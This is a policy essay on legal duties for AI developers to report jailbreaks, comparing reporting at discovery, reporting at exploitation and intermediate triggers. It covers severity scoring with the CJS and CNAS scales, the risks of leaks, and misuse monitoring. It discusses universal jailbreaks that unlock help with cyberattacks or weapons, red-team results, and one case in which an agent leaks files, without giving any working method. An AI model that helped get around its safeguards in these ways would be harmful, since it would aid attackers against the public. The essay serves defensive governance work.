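Bieringer and colleagues make the best case against collecting such reports. They argue that virtually all AI models are already known to have potential vulnerabilities, so reporting should focus on which vulnerabilities attackers exploit. They also warn that AI incidents could overwhelm the slow procedures companies use for software. An attack on a model may be a single altered input, and there can be hundreds of ways to produce one.

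This is a good argument against reporting every jailbreak, but a weaker one against reporting severe ones. An authority may know that all models have weaknesses without knowing that a particular method currently gets a particular model to help with nerve agents. Bieringer and colleagues suggest that companies share harmful inputs in batches to save work. That might suit minor jailbreaks, but a report of a severe one could arrive too late if it waits for a batch.

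The number of reports would also depend on how clearly the law defined a reportable jailbreak. Wei and Heim warn that low thresholds can overwhelm a reporting system, while vague ones help companies avoid reporting. They give the example of American carmakers, whose regulator had not made clear which documents about safety defects they had to hand over. Manufacturers denied that defects existed or affected safety, and one later recalled vehicles for the problem the regulator had identified. An AI developer could similarly dispute whether a jailbreak was universal or, under an exploitation trigger, whether the user was malicious.

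### How dangerous would a leak be?

A leaked report of an unexploited jailbreak could give attackers a method that none of them had. The jailbreak might also be easier to use than a leaked software flaw, because some jailbreaks are just text that anyone can paste into a chatbot.

But the developer of a hosted model can respond faster than a router manufacturer. It can change its filters for all users at once, while router owners have to install an update. It can also look for the leaked method in whatever logs it keeps. A leak would therefore be most harmful if the developer had no effective fix. For an open-weight model, the harm could last indefinitely, because nobody can recall copies that have already been downloaded.

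A developer could report a jailbreak but keep the prompt on its own systems, telling the authority only which model is affected, what kind of help the jailbreak unlocks and how it is responding. The Cyber Resilience Act's early warning is similarly brief. The authority could not check the developer's assessment from such a brief report, but its staff could test the jailbreak on the developer's premises. This would take longer but leave no copy of the method in a government database.

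A report could also reveal a laboratory's progress to competitors. Ding (2026), in *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals*, models a laboratory that finds a dangerous capability and can warn defenders about it. The warning also hints at how far the laboratory's research has advanced, so a rival may make its next investment sooner. That reaction hurts advanced laboratories most, so they withhold warnings more often. In the model, paying laboratories to report produces more warnings but also makes each warning more likely to speed up the rival. Adding a confidential channel can greatly reduce this effect.

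Ding's result is theoretical and concerns voluntary warnings about what a model can do. A report of failed safeguards would usually reveal less about a company's progress than such a warning, and a legal duty to report would make it harder for the company to stay silent. Ding's model still gives another reason to keep reports confidential, besides the danger from criminals and spies.

### What could an authority do with the information?

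A CSIRT can respond to attacks on routers with measures such as asking network operators to block traffic. These measures would do little against a jailbreak of a hosted model, because the attacker is a customer, the traffic looks like any other customer's, and only the developer can change the safeguards.

An authority could still do some things the developer cannot. It could test the method on competitors' models, check independently whether the fix works, or ask intelligence agencies whether any group they watch has discussed the technique. It might also restrict access to the model, as the US government did with Claude Fable 5.

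All of this takes technical staff and legal powers. Arnold and Llerena warn that if reports sit in a state agency with limited authority, society bears the burden of reporting without getting most of the benefit. They also criticise state laws that restrict agencies from sharing what they learn about companies' internal use of AI. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found similar problems with voluntary reporting to the US government. No office was clearly responsible for receiving reports about AI capabilities, and there was no clear way to settle disagreements between a company and its testers about the severity of a finding. The Fable 5 dispute two years later centred on a disagreement of this kind.

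The most persuasive objection to a duty to report at discovery is that the agency receiving the report may be unable to do anything about a jailbreak nobody has used. This is partly an objection to weak agencies, because such an agency could do little more about a jailbreak that had been used. It could at least pass that report to the police, who would have a suspect to look for.

### Is exploitation better evidence that a danger is real?

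Attackers are known to have used only a small share of published software flaws, so evidence of an attack helps identify the flaws that matter. Nobody has a comparable figure for jailbreaks, because there is no public list of confirmed universal jailbreaks and no record of which ones criminals later used.

Developers can test a jailbreak's severity directly by giving the jailbroken model a set of dangerous tasks and comparing its answers with those of an unprotected model and with what an attacker could find elsewhere. These tests show how much help the jailbroken model gives, but not whether anyone wants that help or could use it to build a working weapon.

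Evidence of exploitation shows whether anyone wants the help a jailbroken model can give. It also shows which inputs attackers actually choose, which Bieringer and colleagues point out is useful because the number of inputs a defender could test is potentially infinite. That is a good reason to report exploitation, but it doesn't count against also reporting severe jailbreaks earlier.

Exploitation is not always proof of serious danger, either, because a malicious user may obtain only freely available information.

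### Could the first misuse be the disaster?

With ordinary software, a report from the first known victim often protects others. One company reports a break-in, the manufacturer writes a fix, and thousands of customers install it before the attackers reach them. The same may be true of jailbreaks used for hacking. But if a jailbreak helped someone make a biological weapon, a report after the first successful use might come too late, because that use could kill many people.

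Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, give three conditions that together justify alerting authorities before any harm occurs:

- There is little time to intervene.
- Severe and irreversible harm is likely if nobody acts.
- No single organisation can see both the source of the risk and the resulting harm.

One paper tested a set of escalation criteria against ten incidents and found a class of cases in which the developer sees its model help with a weapon but cannot see what the user does next. If a law requires reports only after harm is confirmed, the developer may never have anything to report in these cases. The paper cites as a precedent the World Health Organization's rules, which require countries to report any case of smallpox, however few people are ill.

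This supports reporting before harm, but not necessarily at discovery. A case of smallpox means that somebody already has the disease. The closer AI equivalent is a user who has obtained help with a weapon, and Gomez and colleagues focus mainly on such events in real use rather than on test results. An unused jailbreak also seems to fail their second condition, because severe harm is possible but unlikely. Most people who came across the method would have neither the wish nor the skill to build a weapon with it.

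Authorities may even have more time to act after someone misuses an AI model than after someone exploits a software flaw. An intruder can empty a database within hours of breaking in, while somebody with instructions for a weapon still has to buy materials and build a working one. A duty to report that begins at exploitation could therefore produce a useful warning in the most dangerous cases, provided the developer notices the misuse. Developers will often miss it, and a report made at discovery may then be the only one an authority gets before an attack.

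### Would a report help other developers?

A jailbreak may work on models from several companies. Bieringer and colleagues explain that the main kinds of attack on AI generally do not depend on a particular model, whereas most software flaws are specific bugs. If one developer keeps a jailbreak to itself while it writes a fix, its competitors' models may remain exposed, and the competitors would have no reason to look for misuse of a method they don't know about.

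Secrecy agreements can stop the researcher who found the jailbreak from warning other affected developers, but developers have a way to warn each other. According to Barton-Cooper and Gleave, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Outsiders cannot currently tell whether warnings about a severe jailbreak reach everyone affected, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the Forum to publish how much its members use the agreement.

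A developer could also warn other developers without going through an authority, much as the Cyber Resilience Act will require for flaws in components. For AI models it is harder to know whom to warn, because no shared component identifies the affected companies. An authority could test the jailbreak on several models and warn only the developers whose safeguards failed. It would also be more neutral than a competitor. Wei and Heim say policymakers may need to clarify how competition law affects the sharing of safety information.

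It is unclear how often universal jailbreaks transfer between models with the latest safeguards. If adapting a jailbreak to each new model takes days, early warning is less useful to other developers, though it would still help their testers decide where to start.

### Would a discovery trigger discourage testing?

A company that must report every severe flaw it finds has a reason to find fewer. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) models a version of this problem in which a firm does not know how dangerous its product is but can pay to find out. If disclosure is voluntary, the firm publishes good results and hides bad ones. Customers become wary of firms that publish nothing, but they cannot tell whether a firm is hiding a bad result or never tested.

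If disclosure is mandatory, a firm can no longer hide a bad result, so testing is worth less to it and fewer firms test. The public then learns everything firms know, though firms have learned less. Polinsky and Shavell show that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, depending on the costs and on how much customers gain from the information.

The result depends on when firms must pay for harm. If they must compensate victims only when they have been careless, the problem remains. Under strict liability, where they must pay however careful they were, the two rules have the same effect because customers no longer need to worry about the risk. Mandatory disclosure would be the better rule if the government could perfectly control how much firms tested, but in practice regulators know too little to do this. American rules, for example, require bicycle manufacturers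 to test brakes for a rider weighing 150 pounds, but not for a heavier one.

The model only partly fits AI reporting. In the model, firms lose money because customers see the bad news and buy less, but a confidential report to an authority would not reach customers unless it leaked. AI developers have more reason to fear what the authority might do. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* lists the threat of regulatory enforcement as one of the barriers to sharing test results with the government. After the Fable 5 shutdown, a developer could reasonably see that threat as real.

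Developers may also fear lawsuits. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) argues that AI companies might avoid investigating or documenting risks because the records could later help a victim prove negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that OpenAI testified in April 2026 in favour of a bill to limit liability for mass harm from frontier AI, and later retreated from that position. The testimony is evidence that OpenAI worries about liability, but not that this worry leads it to test less.

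#### Evidence from cybersecurity

The best evidence on how such fears change behaviour comes from ordinary cybersecurity. *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (Schwarcz, Wolff and Woods, 2023), which draws on more than 60 interviews with lawyers, investigators, insurers and regulators, found that lawyers who manage the response to a break-in increasingly tell investigators not to write a final report, in case a court makes the company hand it over. One lawyer estimated that about 75% of his cases produced a written report before a 2020 ruling against the bank Capital One, and that fewer than 25% did afterwards. Investigators said that companies without a report found it harder to learn from the attack.

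Lawyers also interfere with security assessments done before any break-in, which are closer to jailbreak testing. Several lawyers said they removed alarming language, and one had told a security firm to leave a particularly bad report as a draft. But most interviewees thought the possibility of companies giving up the assessments was "more theoretical rather than real", because the benefit of better security outweighed the legal risk.

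A discovery trigger might therefore affect what AI developers write down more than whether they test. The evidence for this is thin, because the interviews were about the fear of lawsuits, not a duty to report each serious finding, and none of these sources measures how much testing AI developers do before and after a reporting law. Developers could also respond in ways the interviews do not cover, such as giving outside testers less access or closing a bounty programme. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note Anthropic's warning that researchers may sell a jailbreak on the black market if they have no legitimate, well-paid place to report it.

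#### Possible remedies

The most direct remedy is to require testing. Arnold and Llerena explain that if a company has to report only when it carries out a risk assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for that assessment, the company gains by doing a poor one or none at all. The EU AI Act already requires adversarial testing of the most capable general-purpose models, which makes it harder for developers to avoid discovering flaws altogether. A developer could still hire weaker testers or give them less time.

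A law could also make reports less dangerous to the company. Arnold and Llerena suggest letting companies combine and anonymise reports, though an anonymous report would be little use to an authority that needed to check a fix. The law could instead bar plaintiffs from using the reports in court. In a survey of healthcare providers that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said such protection would make them more likely to report incidents. They were individuals describing what they would do, so the result may not apply to companies. The protection could also deprive victims of evidence.

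Van der Merwe and colleagues propose treating a company's investigation and documentation of risks as evidence that it was not negligent, or replacing negligence with strict liability for some risks. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) takes a more favorable view of existing law, arguing that better documentation can make AI development both safer and cheaper, partly because American courts already consider reasonable practice when they judge negligence. On that view, good records would help a careful developer defend itself, but they could hurt a developer that had confirmed a severe jailbreak and left it unfixed.

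### Would an exploitation trigger discourage monitoring?

If the duty to report begins with evidence of misuse, a company can avoid the duty by not looking for misuse. It could keep logs for a shorter time, for instance, or investigate fewer suspicious accounts. None of the available studies tests whether AI developers would do this.

The closest evidence concerns the wording of American data breach laws. Some states did not require companies to report the theft of encrypted data, which a thief cannot normally read. A study that Wei and Heim cite found that companies also failed to report breaches in which the thief had taken the encryption key. States that closed the loophole then saw 13.1% fewer consumer complaints about data breaches. Companies evidently took advantage of a narrow reporting rule, but by relying on an exemption rather than by choosing not to learn of breaches.

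In interviews about cybersecurity records, Schwarcz and colleagues found the most interference with records after a break-in, which is when an exploitation trigger would apply. They also found that lawyers routinely refused to give regulators and police written documents about the breach. Fear of liability is therefore at least as much a problem for an exploitation trigger as for a discovery trigger, although critics of early reporting tend to raise it only against a discovery trigger.

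An AI company that knows a user is dangerous could have other legal duties. An article in Lawfare discusses whether AI companies that determine a user is a serious danger to others should have a duty to protect potential victims, similar to the duty therapists have in 29 American states. If courts adopted this idea, companies that monitored their users closely would take on more responsibility than those that did not.

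Developers have their own reasons to monitor how people use their models, such as stopping criminals before they cause a scandal and finding out which safeguards fail. A law could set a minimum standard for monitoring and keeping logs, but this would somewhat reduce users' privacy. Minimum testing standards avoid this problem because testers can attack a model without reading anyone's messages. An authority would also find it easier to check whether a company had done the required tests than to prove that it should have noticed a particular user.

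### A simple model of costs and benefits

Whether reporting at discovery is worthwhile depends on how the benefit of an early warning compares with the cost of handling the report and the risk of a leak. A simple version of the comparison is that early reporting is worthwhile when

p × B > c + q × H

Here p is the chance that someone will later exploit the flaw, and B is the harm the authority would avert by hearing about the flaw at discovery instead of at exploitation. c is the handling cost, q is the chance of a leak, and H is the harm a leak would do.

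The two cases below are invented. They show how the calculation works and are not estimates of real risks.

| | Software flaw | Universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of later exploitation (p) | 0.02 | 0.2 |
| Harm averted by hearing early (B) | €100,000 | €10 million |
| Handling cost (c) | €1,000 | €20,000 |
| Chance of a leak (q) | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Harm from a leak (H) | €5 million | €50 million |
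| Expected benefit (p × B) | €2,000 | €2 million |
| Expected cost (c + q × H) | €6,000 | €520,000 |
| Is early reporting worthwhile? | No | Yes |

For the software flaw, €5,000 of the €6,000 cost comes from the risk of a leak. If the authority could keep reports perfectly secure, the cost would fall to €1,000 and early reporting would be worthwhile. For the jailbreak, handling the report accounts for only €20,000 of the €520,000, so even a much more expensive review would not change whether early reporting is worthwhile.

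The result for the jailbreak depends heavily on what the authority can do. If B falls below €2.6 million, the expected benefit is less than €520,000 and early reporting is no longer worthwhile. That could easily happen if the authority only filed the report, or if the developer would have fixed the jailbreak just as quickly on its own. But B would be higher if nobody was likely to notice the misuse, because without a report at discovery, the authority might not learn of the jailbreak until after an attack.

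B is also the hardest number to estimate, because it may depend on a very rare disaster. A value of €10 million could represent a one in 1,000 chance of preventing €10 billion in harm. If the true chance were one in 10,000, B would be €1 million and the answer would reverse. A legislator could not tell from existing data which chance was closer to the truth.

The chance of exploitation, p, is also uncertain. With the other figures unchanged, early reporting of the jailbreak is worthwhile only if p is above 5.2%. A quick fix lowers p, since the jailbreak is dangerous only while it works. If the same method were used on an open-weight model, p might be much higher, but B could be close to zero if neither the developer nor the authority could do anything about it.

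The formula leaves out the duty's effect on testing, which could matter more than any of the costs in the table. In the invented case, each jailbreak report produces a net gain of €1.48 million. Suppose a developer would normally find ten such jailbreaks, but the duty to report makes it test less and find only nine. The nine reports are worth €13.32 million in total. If the missed jailbreak is expected to do more harm than that, the duty has made the public less safe.

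## Which triggers lie between discovery and exploitation?

A legislator who finds a discovery trigger too broad and an exploitation trigger too late has at least four other options. Each can be written as one sentence of model law. The deadlines here are only examples.

| Rule | Model wording |
|---|---|
| Severity | A developer that confirms a severe flaw in a released model's safeguards must notify the authority within 72 hours. |
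| Time limit | A developer that has not fixed a severe flaw within 14 days of confirming it must notify the authority the next day. |
| Circulation | A developer must notify the authority within 24 hours of learning that the public can obtain a working method for getting past its safeguards against serious harm. |
| Attempted misuse | A developer must notify the authority within 24 hours of obtaining credible evidence that someone has tried to get past its safeguards in order to cause serious harm, whether or not the attempt succeeded. |

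The next table applies these rules, along with pure discovery and pure exploitation triggers, to the five test cases. It assumes that the public can already use the model, that the jailbreak in cases A to D is severe, and that the developer has reproduced the flaw.

| Trigger | A. Private report | B. Public post | C. Account seeking a weapon | D. Open-weight model | E. Agent leaks files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
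| Discovery | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Severity | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the law defines "severe" |
| Time limit | Only if unfixed after 14 days | Only if unfixed after 14 days | Only if unfixed after 14 days | Yes, after 14 days | Only if severe and unfixed after 14 days |
| Circulation | No | Yes | Only if the method is also public | Only if the method is public | Arguable, since anyone can open the web page |
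| Attempted misuse | No | Not until somebody tries it | Yes, if the evidence of intent is credible | Only if someone tells the developer | Perhaps, if the leak counts as serious harm |
| Exploitation | No | No | Yes, if a malicious user got the help | Only if someone tells the developer | Yes, if an attacker did it |

In case A, where a tester privately reports a universal jailbreak, only a discovery trigger or the severity rule would produce a prompt report. The severity rule would not require a developer to report a jailbreak that only makes a model swear or repeat what is in any textbook, but the developer could do so voluntarily, as manufacturers may under the Cyber Resilience Act. The word "released" would exclude most of the jailbreaks described earlier, because testers found them before the public could use the model. A legislator who wanted those reported would have to leave the word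 out.

The time-limit rule lets a developer fix a flaw before having to report it to an authority. This partly answers the experts who objected in 2023 to reporting unfixed flaws. But every report the authority received would concern a flaw the developer had failed to fix, and such reports would do the most damage if they leaked.

The number of days is also hard to choose, because developers have published little about how long repairs take. OpenAI says that no fix for what private testers found in GPT-5.6 took more than 36 days. If the rule had applied before release, a 14-day limit might have produced some reports and a 40-day limit none. The waiting period makes little sense for open-weight models, which the developer cannot repair.

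The circulation rule is the easiest to enforce, because a public post usually has a date and anyone can try the method. The developer does not have to guess at a user's intentions. But the rule would miss methods that criminals trade privately. A researcher ignored by a developer could also force it to report by posting the jailbreak online, which is the most dangerous way to disclose one. Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that some dissatisfied researchers already publish flaws to force a quick fix.

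The attempted-misuse rule resembles the Council's 2023 proposal for software, which covered failed attacks. The rule's usefulness depends on how well developers can identify serious attempts. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes a method Anthropic has used since June, in which Claude assesses each conversation right after it responds. Claude records the kind of harm, whether it refused, and how urgently a person should review the conversation. On Fable 5, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful, and 94% of the high-priority ones.

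Those figures measure agreement with another AI system, not with users' actual intentions. The method also has a false-positive rate of 1%, so a service with a million harmless conversations a day would get about 10,000 false alarms daily. A duty to report every flagged attempt would be useless, so the law would have to limit the duty to attempts that a person had reviewed and found credible.

A rule designed to catch misuse early can still miss cases. Gomez and colleagues propose that any observed help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons should be escalated immediately, without waiting for harm. When they applied their full set of criteria to ten incidents, they escalated the 2025 espionage campaign but discarded an alleged plot to use the poison ricin, which they class as a near miss.

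A law could also combine these rules. Developers might have to report the most severe jailbreaks once confirmed, the next most severe after 14 days without a fix, and lesser ones only if they became public or someone tried to misuse them. Under the cost-benefit model, this would reserve the earliest reports for the flaws where a warning could prevent the most harm. However, when a developer had to report a jailbreak, and whether it had to at all, would depend heavily on how the law defined "severe".

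### How could severity be judged?

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic published an early draft of a Cyber Jailbreak Severity framework, or CJS. Quartz (2026) reports that it is working on the scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The levels run from CJS-0 (none) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and each is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. A scorer rates the jailbreak on four axes:

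- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 requires output at the level of an expert, or a significant acceleration of experts' work, with severe consequences if misused.
- Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack for which the method works. A method that works on only one vulnerability scores zero.
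- Ease of weaponisation is how little effort and skill with AI models an attacker needs to turn the method into a working attack, once they have it.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the method.

An attacker gains less capability from unreliable answers, such as the false login details in the 2025 espionage campaign, because telling good output from bad takes expertise.

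A capability gain of zero ends the scoring at CJS-0. Otherwise, the sum of the four scores determines a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but never lower. They might raise it because a single output is dangerous in itself (such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software), because no fix is likely soon, or because the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with another.

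CNAS proposes describing jailbreaks on four axes, without numerical scores or a total. Universality is whether the jailbreak works for a single prompt, many prompts in one field, or many across several fields. Depth is whether it works for one answer, a longer conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent. Unlocks refers to how dangerous the resulting help is, including whether people could get it elsewhere. Diffusion is how far the jailbreak has spread, from one sophisticated team, to groups sharing methods, to a published technique, to a published prompt.

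Suppose a tester discovers a method that gets a hosted model to find unknown flaws in common server software and write working attacks on them. The method works on most types of flaw the tester tries, usually on the first attempt, and the model can carry out a long attack on its own. No other available tool can do this. The tester has told only the developer, and the developer is keeping the method confidential.

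| Question | CJS draft | CNAS axes |
|---|---|---|
| How much does the attacker gain? | Capability gain: 4 | Unlocks: severe harm that was otherwise out of reach |
| For how many tasks does it work? | Breadth: high | Universality: many requests in one field |
| How long a task can the model do? | No separate axis | Depth: long tasks as an agent |
| How hard is it to use? | Ease of weaponisation: high | No separate axis |
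| Who can obtain it? | Discoverability: 0 | Diffusion: one sophisticated team |

On both scales, this jailbreak is very dangerous, but hardly anyone has it. If the tester then posted the prompt online, the model would behave the same, but discoverability would rise from zero to its full score and diffusion to its highest step.

Secrecy lowers a flaw's CJS total, which is sensible when deciding how urgently to respond. But a reporting threshold based on that total would exempt some of the secret flaws that the severity rule is supposed to reveal. A legislator could avoid this by basing the threshold on capability gain and breadth alone, and using the other axes to set the deadline.

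The depth axis on the CNAS scale would help with jailbreaks that testers develop over time. UK AISI's attack on Fable 5, for example, worked on single questions before it partly worked on longer tasks. Such a jailbreak would move up the depth axis, and a law could specify the step at which the duty to report began. The CJS draft has no such axis, although an attack that works on longer tasks would probably also raise the capability gain.

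The industry seems to be settling on a scale like the CJS. Ferreira (2026), in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks*, reports that in November the Frontier Model Forum proposed a rating system modelled on CVSS, the standard ten-point scale for software flaws. It grades jailbreaks by capability gain, scope and ease of deployment, which closely match three of Anthropic's axes.

CVSS has a weakness as a model because its scores measure how bad misuse could be but not how likely it is. *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from Resilient Cyber, cites research that found organisations choosing repairs by CVSS severity alone did no better than if they had chosen at random. CISA has since replaced federal repair deadlines based on CVSS with a method that also considers evidence of exploitation.

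The scores also leave out how a company uses the model. As Resilient Cyber points out, the same jailbreak is far more dangerous in an agent that controls a company's production systems than in a customer service chatbot. The developer may not know which of these a customer has built.

### Who should do the scoring?

Developers can score a jailbreak's severity fastest because they have the model, the logs and the staff, but they also benefit from a low score. Barton-Cooper and Gleave note that companies like to advertise how well their models withstand outside testing, so admitting to a universal jailbreak is embarrassing. If the duty to report depended on severity, a low score would also spare the developer that duty.

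The rule against lowering a provisional CJS level does little to prevent this, since a developer can score the axes low from the start. This is easiest on the capability gain axis, where a zero ends the scoring. In its defence in the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic essentially argued for a zero, based on its own tests.

A jailbreak that works on several companies' models creates a further difficulty. Each company could argue that its own model adds nothing, because an attacker can already get the same help from a jailbroken competitor. Every company would then score zero for a flaw they all share. A law could prevent this by comparing the jailbroken model only with tools whose safeguards are working.

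One remedy is to let developers do the scoring but make their scores easier to challenge. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want developers to publish scoring rules detailed enough for an outside specialist to apply, and to let an independent expert hear appeals. A company could overrule the expert only if its leadership signed off, and published statistics would include the number of times this happened.

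CNAS would have CAISI and the National Security Agency do the scoring. The two agencies would also meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders had the advantage. Government scorers have no product to protect, and they may know things about hostile groups that companies do not. But a government on bad terms with a developer may prefer a high score, and many countries have no office with the necessary skills.

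Non-profits could also do the work. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) compares the cost of reliably jailbreaking four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. The safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests, but breaking either Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300. A price is harder to dispute than a judgement of "high" or "medium", and FAR.AI tested all four models under identical conditions. However, the price measures only how easily the safeguards fail, not how much harm follows. FAR.AI also tests models for developers, so it has relationships with some of the companies it ranks.

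Maintaining the scale is a separate job from applying it. Resilient Cyber argues that a scale owned by the companies whose models it rates will lack credibility, and suggests handing it to an established security organisation, preferably OWASP, a non-profit that is developing a scoring system for AI vulnerabilities. The article's author is a founding member of the scoring project.

A law could rely less on the developer's judgement by starting the duty when either the developer or the tester who found the flaw scores it above the threshold. The authority could decide the final score later. Some reports would be unnecessary, and a few testers might inflate their scores, but disputes over the score would no longer delay the warning.

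### Who would receive the reports, and what would they contain?

For the invented jailbreak, a notice that left out the prompt could be as short as this:

> On 3 March we confirmed a method that makes our current model, through its paid API, write working attacks on several types of server software. We have provisionally rated it critical. One outside tester has the method, and we have found no sign of misuse. We are testing a fix.

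With this information, an authority could decide whether to send its own testers, ask intelligence agencies about related activity, or wait. Anyone who stole the notice would learn that the model has a weakness and roughly what it makes possible. That would help an attacker, but less than a similar notice about a router, because attackers already assume that every AI model has jailbreaks.

The CERT Coordination Center's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a public note dated 25 April, is a precedent for describing jailbreaks without giving readers the means to use them. It described two methods in general terms. One affected eight services, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven. Nearly identical wording worked on all of them. The center rated the jailbreaks as low severity on their own, but warned that such a widespread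 weakness increased the risk of an attack.

The centre had notified five companies on 6 March, Meta on 18 March and X on 8 April, so most had 50 days before publication, while X had 17. According to the note, various companies gave statements and changed their services. Yet it lists a statement from only one of the seven, DeepSeek, which called the problem a traditional jailbreak and not a vulnerability in its system's architecture. It lists the status of the other six as "unknown". The case shows that one organisation can warn most of the industry about a shared flaw but cannot make companies answer.

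FLARE-AI, the reporting form by Longpre and colleagues, could make such warnings easier to send. A reporter answers a few questions about the kind of flaw, and the form shows only the relevant fields, six of which are compulsory. The reporter can download the finished report, or have the system send it to several developers, coordinators and incident databases at once. The 12 existing channels that Longpre and colleagues surveyed ask for between seven and 53 pieces of information, and only three accept anonymous reports.

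FLARE-AI's best-documented use is a trial in the summer of 2025, in which security researchers filed reports on real flaws they had found earlier. The public release followed in July 2026. Barton-Cooper and Gleave describe the project as early-stage and dependent on developers choosing to take part.

The clearinghouse that Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose would go further, but it does not exist yet. It would check the identity of people submitting reports, and outside specialists would help confirm that a model's answers were dangerous. Developers would get a limited period to fix the flaw before the researcher could publish. Participating companies would pay for the researchers' rewards, and the clearinghouse would publish how many jailbreaks each model had, how severe they were and how long the fixes took. Those statistics would help a legislator choose a sensible time limit.

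The clearinghouse would take reports about released models from users and outside researchers. It would therefore miss flaws that developers found themselves, unless a law required developers to report those to the clearinghouse too.

According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing*, the private channel between developers dates from March 2025, when member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities specific to frontier AI. The Forum gives jailbreaks as one example. Meserole (2026) confirmed that the Forum maintains the channel in testimony to a US House subcommittee in June. It is not clear how many jailbreaks members have shared through it.

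The agreement could get a warning to competitors faster than any government office could, but it does not cover companies outside the Forum, and no authority checks what members choose to share. A law could let a developer meet part of its duty by warning the Forum's members, but still require the short notice to an authority.

### What are the main objections?

#### Companies and authorities would argue about the scores

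Fable 5 shows how long such an argument can last. Intermediate rules can narrow these disputes, though not end them, by using thresholds that a developer can test with its own data. Gomez and colleagues criticise the EU AI Act for terms such as "serious harm to a person's health", which a developer has no practical way to measure. They contrast it with DORA, the EU's rules on digital security in finance, which sets numerical thresholds, such as an incident that affects more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients.

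The equivalent for a jailbreak might be the share of a fixed set of dangerous questions that it gets the model to answer, and how often it works. Companies would argue about which questions belong in the set, but they could do so before anyone found the jailbreak. The authority would have to keep the questions confidential and replace them from time to time; otherwise, developers could train their models to refuse those questions and little else.

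#### A scale for cyberattacks may not suit biology

The CJS draft covers only cyberattacks, and parts of it would apply poorly to other risks. A tester can run an AI-written attack on an isolated computer to see whether it works, but nobody can safely test instructions for a biological weapon that way. Estimates of the capability gain would therefore depend much more on experts' opinions.

Ease of weaponisation is even harder to transfer from cyberattacks to biological weapons. A model that acts as an agent can carry out most of a cyberattack itself, but someone making a pathogen needs materials, equipment and practical skill. A biological jailbreak might score low on ease of weaponisation even if it removed the last serious obstacle for a person who already had a laboratory.

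The reply is to keep the general rule but set a separate threshold for each field. The CNAS axes could provide a common outline because they are not specific to cyberattacks, but a biologist would still have to judge what a jailbreak lets someone do. For biology, a law could start from tests developers already use, such as OpenAI's five safety questions or the eight in Anthropic's bounty programme. These measure whether safeguards have failed, not whether the answers would lead to a working weapon. A legislator might accept this limitation and set a lower threshold for biology, because the first successful misuse could kill many people.

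#### Deadlines would reward superficial fixes

Under the time-limit rule, a developer could block the exact prompt on day 13 and declare the flaw fixed, even though attackers would only need to reword the prompt to get around the block. The developer could also block a whole subject to meet the deadline, which would hurt legitimate users.

A better definition of "fixed" would help with the first problem. The law could require the method and reasonable variations of it to fail in a test run by someone other than the developer. If the method worked again later, the developer would have to count the 14 days from the original confirmation. Trajectory Labs needed only five days to revive an old method against Fable 5's improved safeguards, so such revivals would not be rare. A temporary block on a whole subject could briefly pause the deadline while the developer built a narrower filter.

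Outside tests take time and money, so an authority could not retest every minor jailbreak, but it could retest the few that crossed a high threshold. Without those tests, the CJS draft would further tempt developers to overstate their fixes, because reviewers may raise a jailbreak's level when no fix is likely soon. A developer that admitted it had no fix could receive a worse score than one that merely blocked a prompt and called that a fix.
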